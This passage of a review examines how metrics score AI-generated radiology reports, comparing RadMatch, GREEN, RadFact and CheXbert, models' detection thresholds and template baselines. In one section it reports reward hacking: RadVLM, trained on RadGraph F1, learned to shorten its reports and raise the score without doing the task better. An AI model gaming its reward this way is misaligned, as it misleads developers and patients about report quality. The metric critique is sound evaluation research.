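Corbière and colleagues designed their metric, RadMatch, to record every finding so that a tester can trace each penalty to its source. It works in three stages.

In the first, a language model splits each report into findings and labels each one as normal or abnormal. A hedged abnormality counts as abnormal. The model also records the side of the body, any measurements and any change since an earlier scan, and assigns one of four tiers of significance:

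- Critical findings are life-threatening and need attention within minutes.
- Urgent findings need attention within hours or days. Pneumonia with consolidation is one example.
- Notable findings need follow-up or treatment.
- Routine findings need neither.

The reason for the scan can raise the tier, as in the earlier example of a suspected embolism.

The language model then matches findings about the same abnormality across the two reports, even if one report lists the abnormality as absent. One finding can match several, as when one report describes "bilateral effusions" and the other lists a right and a left effusion.

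In the last stage, RadMatch compares the matched findings on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), location, side, extent, severity, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurements. Fixed rules settle some of these, and a language model grades the rest. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor otherwise. A match with only minor differences is partly right and doesn't count as an error. The main score is the number of errors above the routine tier.

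Corbière and colleagues illustrate the method with a patient who had a scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism:

| Reference report | Model's report | Verdict | Tier | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing | Critical | Yes |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Wrong | Urgent | Yes |
| Not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Unsupported | Urgent | Yes |
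| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right effusion, moderate left effusion | Partly right | Notable | No |
| Mild enlargement of the heart | Mild enlargement of the heart | Correct | Notable | No |
| Stable wear of the spine | Worsening wear of the spine | Wrong | Routine | No |

When the reference report doesn't mention pneumonia, RadMatch treats it as absent. But a radiologist can leave out a finding that is present, and RadMatch then counts a model's correct report of it as an error. In one chest CT, a model described a catheter running into the stomach that the reference didn't mention. Corbière and colleagues note that a radiologist could use the record to overrule that error if the catheter was present.

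### RadMatch's rules on detail and certainty

Replacing a diagnosis that calls for action with a generic term counts as a major difference. The instructions to the language model give the example of writing "opacity" instead of "pneumonia". If the diagnosis calls for no action, as when a model writes "hypodense lesion" for a simple cyst, the difference is minor.

The rules are more lenient about added detail. A model isn't penalized for naming a lung segment where the reference names only the lobe, or for giving a size that the reference lacks. It could invent the size, since the reference contains nothing to contradict it. But an added diagnosis that calls for action is a major error if the reference doesn't support it. An example is writing "hepatic metastasis" where the radiologist wrote "indeterminate hepatic lesion".

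For certainty, RadMatch uses a ladder:

| Step | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Consistent with", "diagnostic of" |
| 2 | "Suspicious for", "probably" |
| 3 | "Possibly", "may represent", "cannot be excluded" |
| 4 | "Less likely" |
| 5 | "Unlikely", "no definite" |
| 6 | "No", "no evidence of" |

A difference of one step is minor, and a difference of two or more is major. If the reference is "pneumonia", then "probable pneumonia" counts as partly right and isn't scored as an error, but "possible pneumonia" counts as wrong. The ladder therefore favors the kind of hedge McCoubrie recommends, which names the more likely cause, over one that leaves the causes unranked. Some steps are debatable. The ladder puts "possibly" and "cannot be excluded" on the same step, but the radiologists surveyed by Lakhani and colleagues rated "possibly" as clearly more certain than "not excluded".

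Under a stricter rule for critical findings, any added hedge makes the match wrong. For example, "probable pulmonary embolism" is an error if the reference states the embolism outright. This makes sense if the image clearly shows the clot, because a doctor who has to act within minutes needs a plain statement.

The rule works badly when the image is unclear. Take the faint line that has a 10% chance of being a pneumothorax, and suppose the reference either states a definite pneumothorax or doesn't mention one. The expected number of errors is:

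- 0.10 if the model leaves the line out, since it is wrong only when the reference has a pneumothorax
- 0.90 if the model writes "pneumothorax"
- 1 if the model writes "possible pneumothorax", which is either unsupported or an improper hedge

The hedged warning scores worst, though it may be the safest policy for the patient. A missed finding and an unsupported one each add one error, so stating a finding outright scores better than omitting it only when the finding is more than 50% likely to be in the reference. That is far above the 5% threshold in the earlier pneumothorax example. A hospital could correct for this by applying its own weights to RadMatch's stored records, but a developer who minimizes the published count would get a model that leaves out unlikely emergencies.

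Speculative findings also raise a model's error count when they are hedged. Corbière and colleagues added three hedged abnormal findings to each of 200 chest X-ray reports, and the average count rose by 2.3 errors per report. Adding five generic normal statements raised it by less than 0.1.

### The five answers under three metrics

Suppose the reference report for the feverish patient is "Right lower lobe pneumonia". The scores below come from applying the published rules by hand, not from running the software. The CheXbert scores use only the labels for pneumonia and atelectasis, and the RadFact scores are based on the assumption that the method applies logic strictly.

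| Answer | CheXbert F1 | RadFact precision / recall | RadMatch significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No acute abnormality" | 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 |
| "There is an abnormality in the right lung" | 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| "Right lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia or atelectasis" | 0.67 if uncertain counts as present, 0 if absent | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| "Right lower lobe pneumonia" | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| "I cannot tell, a radiologist should read this" | 0 | No claims / 0 | 1 |

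All three metrics rank the committed diagnosis first. RadMatch gives the other four answers the same count, although "no acute abnormality" might lead to the patient being sent home and "I cannot tell" would lead to a radiologist reading the film. Its detailed record, however, lists the first as a contradiction and the second as an omission. RadFact's precision separates the false answer from the vague and hedged ones, but its F1 score would be zero for every answer except the diagnosis.

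If the reference is "Right lower lobe atelectasis", RadMatch's rules would probably give "There is an abnormality in the right lung" a better score than the longer hedged answer, which is more useful. RadMatch's examples of diagnoses that call for action include pneumonia but not atelectasis, so using a generic term for atelectasis is probably only a minor difference, and the vague answer would have no significant errors. The hedged answer would have one, because "may represent" is two steps below a definite statement. The language model that applies the rules might decide otherwise.

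The ranking also changes if the radiologist was less sure. If the reference reads "Right lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia or atelectasis", the hedged answer now has no errors, and "right lower lobe pneumonia" has one because it is too certain. The score therefore depends on how the radiologist worded the report, even when the film and the patient are the same.

Scoring a model's hedges against the radiologist's is a problem if radiologists' hedges are unreliable, as Wang, Lam and colleagues found. A model that corrected for this would give doctors better information but lose points whenever its wording was two steps from the radiologist's.

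### Whether metrics notice altered certainty

To test scoring metrics, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports so that each differed from the original in one respect, and clinicians checked the results. In ten pairs, the rewrite changed the stated certainty in a clinically dangerous way, and in another ten the change was harmless. A good metric would give the dangerous rewrites low scores and the harmless ones high scores.

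| Metric | Average score, dangerous changes | Average score, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 60.3 | 89.7 |
| RadGraph F1 | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| GREEN | 83.8 | 77.5 |

RadGraph F1 and GREEN scored the dangerous changes slightly higher than the harmless ones. The test put both metrics at a disadvantage, because the dangerous pairs kept much of the surrounding text, which raises the overlap, while the harmless pairs often contained little besides the altered words. CheXbert did much better, probably because a dangerous change in certainty often changes a label. But across all types of change in the study, it distinguished poorly between serious and trivial errors, averaging 87.7 for dangerous rewrites and 90.4 for harmless ones.

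Vague wording causes similar trouble. Mall and colleagues, who work for the AI company Harrison.ai, score their model with a metric that extracts findings from both texts and matches them using a medical dictionary. The metric discards words such as "finding" and "lesion" before matching, so a model can't earn credit with those alone. But they acknowledge that it can still accept "a vague but incorrect descriptor" as a match.

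The same metric can penalize a precise answer. Two Harrison.ai models were asked what complication had occurred with a stent in the esophagus. The older model answered that it "appears migrated", which matched the reference. The newer model answered that the stent had slipped out of position and now lay horizontally in the top part of the stomach. This answer was correct and more useful, but the metric marked it wrong because it lacked the word "migrated".

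For chest X-ray reports, Mall and colleagues therefore added a score from a language model that judges the same findings. This reversed the ranking of two versions of their system. The version that tends to give more detail scored lower on the automatic metric (43.1% against 49.7%) but higher with the language model as judge (73.0% against 68.9%). The company designed both scores and regards the language model's as more reliable, so the reversal is better evidence that the choice of metric matters than that the more detailed version is superior.

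### Different reports of the same findings

Jeong and colleagues studied how much a score depends on a radiologist's writing habits. They had a language model rewrite reference reports in up to 12 ways, each changing one habit, such as how many normal findings the report lists. Radiologists compared 480 rewrites with the originals and found differences that could change a patient's treatment in only six. The researchers then scored nine report-drafting models against the original and rewritten references.

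In one case, a model's report missed a small scar-like nodule but correctly described several normal findings. Its GREEN score was 0.833 against the original reference. After the rewrite condensed the reference's normal findings into a short summary, GREEN counted no matches, and the same report scored zero.

Rewriting the reference can also change which model appears best. On a large set of hospital chest X-rays, Libra clearly beat another model, CheXOne, under RadCliQ, a metric that combines several others and that a prominent leaderboard uses by default. Against the 12 kinds of rewritten reference, Libra clearly won only two comparisons and lost six, and the other four had no clear winner.

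Some of these shifts favor broad language. One rewrite merged statements about the heart and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, into a single phrase about the "cardiomediastinal silhouette". This raised MedVersa's RadCliQ result and lowered MedGemma-4B's, though neither model had become better or worse at reading X-rays. MedVersa used "cardiomediastinal" in 60% of its reports on one dataset, compared with 0.7% for MedGemma-4B.

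CRIMSON was the most stable of the clinical metrics that Jeong and colleagues examined closely, partly because it ignores normal findings. The study also varied the hedges, but only by swapping phrases of roughly equal strength, such as "worrisome for" and "concerning for". It therefore shows how the wording of a hedge affects scores, but not how the degree of doubt does.

Jeong and colleagues recommend choosing references that suit the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants brief reports can use brief references. But a brief reference can't confirm the details in a longer report, so a developer who wants to check a model's specific claims needs references at least as specific.

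### What an unmentioned finding means

If a report doesn't mention an effusion, a metric has to treat the effusion as either absent or unknown. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, show how much this choice matters. They trained a VLM to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. A second model, the checker, decided whether the checklist supported one sentence from a report, without access to the image. The VLM earned a reward when the checker's decision matched a label that software had extracted from the patient's report.

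The checklists often left findings out. Vosoughi and colleagues gave the same saved checklists to eight checkers and looked at sentences such as "No pleural effusion" when the label agreed with the sentence but the checklist didn't mention effusion. The share that the checkers accepted ranged from 1% to 97%:

| Checker | Correct negative statements accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% |
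| The checker used in training | 64% |
| MedGemma-4B | 79% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91% |
| Phi-4-mini | 97% |

The size of the checker doesn't explain the differences, since the middle-sized Gemma model accepted more than either the smaller or the larger one. Each percentage comes from 100 verdicts.

The differences also affected how much the VLM seemed to have learned. Vosoughi and colleagues measured this by adding the share of correct sentences accepted to the share of incorrect ones rejected and subtracting 1, so that a checker whose verdicts don't depend on the image scores zero. When the checkers received the checklists as written, training raised the score by 3.8 percentage points with the training checker and by 7.0 with MedGemma. When the researchers entered every unmentioned finding as absent, as they had during training, the gain rose to 6.0 points with the training checker and fell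 to 3.1 with MedGemma.

Neither shift was statistically clear by itself, but the 6.2-point difference between them was (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). The difference was 7.7 points on patients the researchers had kept out of training and development. A developer could therefore report a larger or smaller improvement from the same training by choosing a different checker or rule for missing claims.

Entering unmentioned findings as absent made seven of the eight checkers accept at least 97% of the correct negative statements, but also 90% to 98% of the incorrect ones. Vosoughi and colleagues also tried penalizing the VLM for leaving findings out. It learned to fill in all 12 entries, but they detected no further improvement in how well the checklists separated correct sentences from incorrect ones.

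### How closely metrics and radiologists agree

Researchers usually validate a metric by comparing its scores with radiologists' error counts. Corbière and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same reports. Tau is the share of report pairs on which the rankings agree about which report is worse, minus the share on which they disagree, with an adjustment for ties. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and 0.69 means they agree on about 85%.

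They calculated it on MetricEval-BodyCT, the collection of CT reports with inserted errors mentioned earlier. The collection covers 100 scans of the chest or abdomen, with three altered reports for each. Two radiologists read every altered report. The table gives their agreement with each other and each metric's average agreement with them.

| | All errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | 0.69 | 0.40 |
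| RadMatch | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.16 | 0.16 |

RadMatch also did well on chest X-rays. On the ReXVal reports, its tau with the radiologists' total error counts was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. When radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 scans, they confirmed 94% of the errors it counted, but agreed that only 75 of the 100 errors it had labeled significant were significant. They saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

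This doesn't validate RadMatch's rules on hedges and broad terms. When Corbière and colleagues simply asked the same language model how many significant errors a report contained, its answers agreed with the radiologists about as well as RadMatch did on most tests. On all errors in the CT reports, its answers agreed better than RadMatch's scores, with a tau of 0.66 against 0.53. The detailed rules are useful because they let a tester inspect and dispute each penalty.

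The metrics still measure certainty poorly. Certainty errors made up 14% of the errors that radiologists logged in the CT reports, and only added findings were more common. The two radiologists agreed fairly well on how many certainty errors a report contained, with a tau of 0.59. For RadMatch, CRIMSON, GREEN and RadFact, the tau between the metric's score and the radiologists' count was between −0.05 and 0.09, so the scores were almost unrelated to the number of certainty errors. The comparison used each metric's overall score, which other kinds of error dominate, and RadMatch's separate grades for certainty might do better. But a developer who looks only at the overall score would hardly notice if a model's reports began to express uncertainty more or less accurately.

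Disagreement among radiologists limits how far any metric can settle the matter. The two readers of the CT reports largely agreed on how the reports ranked by number of errors, but much less on how they ranked by number of significant errors. This may be partly because they found fewer than one significant error per report on average, so disagreeing about a single error could change the ranking. The radiologists also judged added findings leniently. Of the ones they logged, they rated 71% as insignificant.

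Agreement was higher in RadPref, a chest X-ray collection, where three chest specialists had an average tau of 0.77 on significant errors. On body CT, however, whether cautious or assertive reports appear to contain fewer significant errors could depend on which radiologist counted them.

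## What happens to errors when a model asserts more or less

A report-drafting model with a lower assertion threshold misses less disease but reports more abnormalities that aren't there. As the threshold falls, each additional real finding comes with more false ones. A model that reads images better can make fewer errors of both kinds, so choosing between a cautious and an assertive model involves more than deciding which error to accept.

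### Ability and threshold

A model can miss a lung opacity because it can't distinguish opacities from healthy lung, or because it requires more evidence than the film provides. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each cause.

Imagine that a model gives each film a score for how strongly it suggests an opacity. Films with an opacity tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, since a faint pneumonia can look less suspicious than a harmless shadow. The model reports an opacity whenever the score exceeds its threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

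d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of films with an opacity on which the model reports one (its sensitivity). F is the share of films without an opacity on which the model reports one (1 minus its diagnostic specificity). The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The distance between the average scores of the two groups is d′, which is zero for a model that can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies. It is positive if the model leans towards not reporting an opacity and negative if it leans towards reporting one.

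In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, and used the CT as the truth. The table compares the radiologists' original X-ray reports with those of AIRead, a drafting model from the company Soombit.ai. The last two columns come from applying the formulas to the published counts.

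| | Opacities reported, of 257 | False alarms, of 221 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 156 (61%) | 33 (15%) | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| AIRead | 200 (78%) | 65 (29%) | 1.31 | −0.11 |

For the radiologists, z(H) is 0.27 and z(F) is −1.04, so d′ is 0.27 + 1.04, or 1.31, the same as AIRead's. Because AIRead's threshold was lower, it reported 44 more opacities than the radiologists and raised 32 more false alarms, or about 0.7 false alarms for each extra opacity. If AIRead lowered its threshold until it found 90% of the opacities, the formulas predict that it would find another 31 and raise about 43 more false alarms, or 1.4 for each extra opacity.

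A different model can have a worse trade-off between missed findings and false alarms at every threshold. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, reported 77% of the opacities, almost the same share as AIRead, but raised 116 false alarms to AIRead's 65. Its d′ is 0.67. Using AIRead instead would have avoided 51 false alarms without missing more opacities.

The formulas assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. They also count "possible opacity" as either a yes or a no, so they describe when a model mentions a finding but not how it hedges.

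Dong and colleagues found that developers can move a model's threshold for saying yes without changing its ability. They asked 44 open language models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity made it more likely to say yes. They then trained four models to imitate their own altered copies, which made the shift permanent with no significant change in how well the models separated good uses from bad ones. Training on the correct answers improved that ability but also moved the threshold. These were text models judging everyday situations, so the result may not carry over to models that read scans.

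### The same votes, different findings

For chest X-rays, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, changed the threshold for asserting a finding while keeping the evidence fixed. Each of 13 model configurations wrote 32 reports per image. Software recorded which of 14 labels each report stated as present, so each label received 0 to 32 votes. The researchers then asserted a finding if it had enough votes. A majority rule requires 17, but a developer can instead choose the number that gives the best score on a set of practice images.

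Whether asserting more raises a model's score depends on how F1 is averaged. Micro-F1 pools the right and wrong assertions for all 14 labels before calculating F1. Macro-F1 calculates F1 for each label and averages the results, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. Suppose a finding is present on 2% of films. A model that never reports it has an F1 of zero for that label, while a model that reports it for every patient has an F1 of about 0.04. If the two are otherwise equal, the second model gets a higher macro-F1, although 98% of its reports of that finding are wrong. Micro-F1 pools those false reports with the model's results on the other labels, so they lower its overall score.

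Choosing the number of votes by macro-F1 instead of using the majority rule raised macro-F1 in all 13 configurations on both of the study's image collections, but it lowered micro-F1 by an average of 0.14 on one of them, IU-Xray. Only 6 of the 13 configurations had a higher macro-F1 there than a program that asserts all 14 labels for every patient.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues estimated the probability of each finding and compared two ways of using the estimates. The first had to assert the set of findings from one of the 32 reports, while the second could combine findings freely. With macro-F1 as the target on IU-Xray, free combination raised the average number of assertions per image from 1.13 to 9.82, and only 3% to 9% of the added assertions were correct. For some labels the threshold was below one in a hundred million, so the system asserted them almost regardless of the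 evidence. On the other collection, MIMIC-CXR, the average rose only from 2.03 to 2.65.

The samples also contained better reports than the rules selected. For 64% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 71% of the IU-Xray images, at least one of the 32 reports agreed with the reference on every label that the researchers could score. When the system aimed for macro-F1 and had to pick one report, another had fewer errors about half the time. Better selection could therefore reduce both omissions and false findings without retraining the model. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers needed the reference report to identify the best sample, and with 32 attempts some will match by luck.

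An overall score can stay nearly the same while the mix of errors changes a lot. In one test on MIMIC-CXR, a second model turned the chosen findings into a written report. This step removed 488 false findings and 215 correct ones, yet micro-F1 rose only from 0.631 to 0.633. A hospital that worries mainly about missed disease might well have preferred the original findings.

### Recovering missed findings by steering

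In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) changed what trained models assert by editing the models' internal activity during report writing. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched off several hundred candidate features one by one and used GREEN to count the errors in the resulting reports. In the final system, they kept the harmful features off and doubled the strength of the helpful ones.

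The table shows the effect on RadVLM, a chest X-ray model, over 3,314 MIMIC-CXR images.

| Significant errors counted by GREEN | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| Errors about earlier scans | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

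The model made 4% more errors, yet its average GREEN score rose from 27.7% to 28.8%. As Nooralahzadeh and colleagues explain, recovering a missed finding both removes an error and adds a match, while a false finding only adds an error. Suppose a report has m matches and e errors. If the model recovers one missed finding and makes k new errors, the score changes from

m / (m + e) to (m + 1) / (m + e + k)

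The new score is higher as long as k is less than (m + e) / m, which is 1 divided by the old score. At a score of 27.7%, the model can make up to 3.6 new errors for each finding it recovers before the score falls, and RadVLM made about two.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as more complete reporting with some repetition of stock phrases. They argue that the change isn't an artifact of GREEN because other metrics, including CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1, also rose. But those metrics can also rise when a model asserts more, so they don't show that it became better at reading the films. The steered model would probably score worse on a metric that only counts errors, such as RadMatch.

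The trade-off was much better on IU-Xray, where the same settings reduced missed findings by 850 while other errors rose by only 137, for a net reduction of 713 errors. That is about one additional error for every six findings recovered. Most IU-Xray films are normal, so some of the recovered findings may have been statements that something was normal, which the reference also contained. A developer who tested the method on only one of the two collections could get a very different estimate of how many other errors it adds per finding recovered, depending on the collection.

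### How training rewards change the length of reports

Developers can also change what a model asserts by retraining it to raise a score. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, had RadVLM write eight reports for each image and trained it to write more like the ones that scored above the group's average. They repeated the training with different scores as the reward. RadCliQ and RadGraph F1 had opposite effects on quality:

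| Reward | Average length in characters | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 |

With RadGraph F1 as the reward, reports shrank by more than half and nearly every other score fell. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model learned to raise the score without doing the task better. The reports probably shrank because a report containing only the most predictable terms has few words that can fail to match. Even RadGraph F1 hardly improved, although the reward used a different version of the metric from the one in the table.

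Rewarding GREEN favors longer reports. According to Corbière and colleagues, when CheXalign's developers used GREEN to judge reports during training, it favored reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that longer answers also partly explain the high GREEN scores they got from two rewards based on text similarity.

In the RadCliQ result, the model's reports were 17% shorter after training, yet its CheXbert F1 rose by 8 points. The model may have become better at recognizing disease, or training may have moved its threshold for reporting findings closer to the best one for these scores. A developer would need separate counts of omissions and false findings to tell which.

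### Why most CT models do worse than a normal template

Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to compare models with a normal template, a fixed report of only normal findings that they assigned to every patient in a dataset without looking at the images. They tested 10 chest X-ray models on three datasets and 13 CT models on four.

| Dataset | Images | Template, significant errors per report | Best model |
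|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | Chest X-ray | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| CT-RATE | Chest CT | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Merlin-CT | Abdominal CT | 5.34 | About the same |

Three chest X-ray models beat the template on MIMIC-CXR, and CheXagent-2 did best. But in 38 of the 41 tests that paired a CT model with a dataset, the model made significantly more errors than the template, up to 3.2 more per report. CT models beat the template in only two tests, both on CT-RATE.

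The template does well because nearly all of its errors are missed findings. A model beats it only by recovering more significant findings than it falsely adds. NV-Reason-CT, the best model on CT-RATE, missed or contradicted 1.29 significant findings per report, about 0.8 fewer than the template, and added only 0.38 unsupported ones, so it beat the template. The other CT models recovered fewer findings and often added many more unsupported ones. No CT model recovered more than 38% of the significant findings in the references, and outside CT-RATE none recovered more than 25%. The CT models added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant findings per report. The best chest X-ray model recovered 49% on MIMIC-CXR. CT is harder partly because each scan contains far more image data than a single X-ray, and because large public training collections have existed longer for chest X-rays.

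Some false findings recurred with little relation to the image. A model called Merlin reported a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 84% of the Merlin-CT scans. Among patients whose reference report described a prostate, the figure was 86%.

A higher threshold wouldn't make every model useful. On CT-RATE, the model CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, one of the two possible causes of the feverish patient's opacity, in 57% of the scans whose reference mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference didn't. NV-Reason-CT reported it in 47% and 11%, respectively. By the formulas above, d′ is about 0.2 for CT-CHAT and 1.15 for NV-Reason-CT. If CT-CHAT raised its threshold until its false-alarm rate also fell to 11%, it would detect only about 15% of the cases. Its developers would have to improve how it reads the scans before either a cautious or an assertive setting would be much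 use.

Some of the unsupported findings may have been real ones missing from the references, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. Corbière and colleagues calculated that, for the model to tie with the template on two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of the unsupported findings in the most favorable test would have to be not counted as errors.

Despite its low error count, the template would be dangerous as a medical report. Every patient with a pneumothorax would get a report saying there is none, and the feverish patient's doctor would read that the lungs are clear. The template also can't draw a radiologist's attention to anything. It scores well because RadMatch's main score gives a missed emergency the same weight as an unsupported finding that needs only routine follow-up. Suppose a CT model recovers one significant finding per report and adds two unsupported ones.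 It makes one more error than the template, but it is the better choice if a miss does more than twice as much harm as a false finding.

Comparing a model with a fixed template is still a useful test of whether the model's assertions are justified. If a model makes a greater number of significant errors than the template, its vendor should be able to show that the findings it recovers are worth the false ones. Corbière and colleagues add that beating the template doesn't prove that a draft saves time, and that proving this would require a study of radiologists at work.

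### A blind comparison in an emergency department

Lim and colleagues also asked three thoracic radiologists to rate the reports for the 478 emergency patients. For each X-ray they rated six reports, one from a radiologist and five from models, without knowing which was which. They could see the film. The ratings covered several kinds of quality:

- Clear language means a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for readability.
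- A hallucination is information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a reference to a phone call with a doctor. This is narrower than an unsupported finding.
- A serious disagreement is a clinically significant miss that the rater considered unacceptable.

The table adds d′ and c for lung opacities, calculated as before from the comparison with CT.

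| Source | Median words | Clear language | Hallucination | Serious disagreement | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 82.9% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.31 | −0.11 |
| Radiologists | 5 | 78.1% | 0.1% | 13.9% | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| MedGemma | 275 | 69.7% | 5.4% | 16.8% | 0.67 | −0.39 |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 24.5% | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| MedVersa | 46 | 88.4% | 12.3% | 25.9% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
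| Lingshu | 32 | 88.0% | 11.0% | 43.0% | 0.25 | 1.11 |

Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. Lingshu's reports were among the clearest, but the raters seriously disagreed with 43% of them, and they mentioned only 16% of the lung opacities. MedGemma's reports were long lists of possibilities and the least clear, yet the raters had far fewer serious disagreements with them. In one patient with a large pneumothorax, MedGemma described a lung that had obviously collapsed on the film as a possible mass, infection, fluid or consolidation.

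MedGemma's lists may have helped its rating, because the rating scheme grades misses and a model that mentions almost everything misses little. It had fewer serious disagreements than MAIRA-2 and MedVersa, even though it was worse than both at telling films with an opacity from films without one. A busy doctor who has to read 275 words about each X-ray might judge it more harshly. The clarity scores are also uncertain, because the raters agreed poorly about them and one consistently marked MedGemma's lists down. Radiologists in Korea usually write very short reports, so raters elsewhere might mind the length less.

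AIRead did well on both clarity and accuracy, so a model can be both clear and accurate. It also had fewer serious disagreements than the radiologists, although its d′ for opacities was no higher. Its lower threshold may explain part of that difference. Unusual working conditions may also have hurt the radiologists' results, since residents wrote most of the reports and, during a long doctors' strike, senior radiologists covered the emergency department on top of their normal duties. However, some radiologists may have seen the CT before finishing the X-ray report, which would have improved their results. At least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

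The study can't show why one model did better than another, because MedGemma and Lingshu differ in their training images, training text, prompts and report style. If Lingshu wrote longer lists, they might contain more false findings and few of the ones it had missed. That seems likely, given a d′ of 0.25 for opacities. To find out, researchers would have to change one model's style and keep everything else the same, as Zhao and colleagues did with vote counts.

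### Models that default to "normal"

Some models appear to call images normal regardless of what the images show. Butsanets and colleagues asked models whether CT and MRI images showed any abnormality. GPT-5 was right 27.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%, both well below chance. Butsanets and colleagues conjecture that safety training made the models avoid identifying abnormalities and default to "no abnormality".

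The GPT-5 result fits this idea. Of the images, 28.1% were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would score 28.1%, almost exactly GPT-5's score. But GPT-5 correctly confirmed 55% of the diseases that were present when the question named them, so it wasn't unwilling to identify disease in general. Gemini scored below 28.1%, so it must have failed on at least a third of the normal images too. It also gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions about a named disease that the image did not show, which a model that habitually denied disease would have got right. Refusals could explain both results, since the scoring looked for an expected "yes" or "no" and would have marked a refusal as wrong.

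Butsanets and colleagues didn't test their conjecture. Testing it would require comparing versions of the same model before and after safety training. Both models also date from 2025, and Google's later Gemini 3 Pro came close to the experts' accuracy on the difficult cases in RadLE 2.0.

Medical models showed the opposite tendency in the same study. When more of the multiple-choice questions offered "no pathology seen" as an option, the accuracy of MedGemma and Lingshu fell, which suggests they tended to answer that disease was present. Yet Lingshu had the highest threshold of any model for reporting opacities in the emergency department. A model can therefore be assertive on multiple-choice questions and cautious in written reports, so a hospital can't predict its behavior on one task from its behavior on the other.

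A tendency not to report disease may also explain some of the results for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a study from Kobe University in Japan, published in August 2026. The researchers gave six models 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which showed one nodule. The nodules averaged 17 mm. Five of the models received a prompt that asked for a concise report and didn't mention nodules, and the sixth received no text prompt. Two radiologists then checked whether each report mentioned a nodule. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

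| Model | Nodules reported, of 154 | False alarms, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma-4B | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but it reported a nodule slightly more often on films without one than on films with one. Its d′ was about zero, so it did no better than if it had mentioned a nodule in a random quarter of its reports. RadVLM found fewer than half as many nodules, but every nodule it reported was real, so of the two models, only RadVLM gives a radiologist a reason to look again at a film.

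The study tested models that were small or no longer current, and did not compare them with human readers. Nodules are also hard for people to detect. In the emergency department, where CT could reveal nodules as small as 4 mm, the radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned only 21% of the nodules and masses.

The low sensitivity also doesn't show that the models couldn't detect the nodules, because a model asked for a concise report may leave out a faint spot that it would have confirmed if asked about it. In the emergency department, MedGemma reported 27% of nodules and masses, with false alarms on 17% of the other films. In the Kobe study, it reported 5% and had no false alarms. The patients, the prompts and perhaps the model version differed, so the cause is unclear. The Kobe researchers suggest testing prompts written for the task. If a direct question about nodules raised sensitivity much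 more than false alarms, the models had been leaving out findings they could recognize. If both rose together, as they would for LLaVA-Rad, the question would only have lowered the threshold for reporting a nodule.

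## Whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

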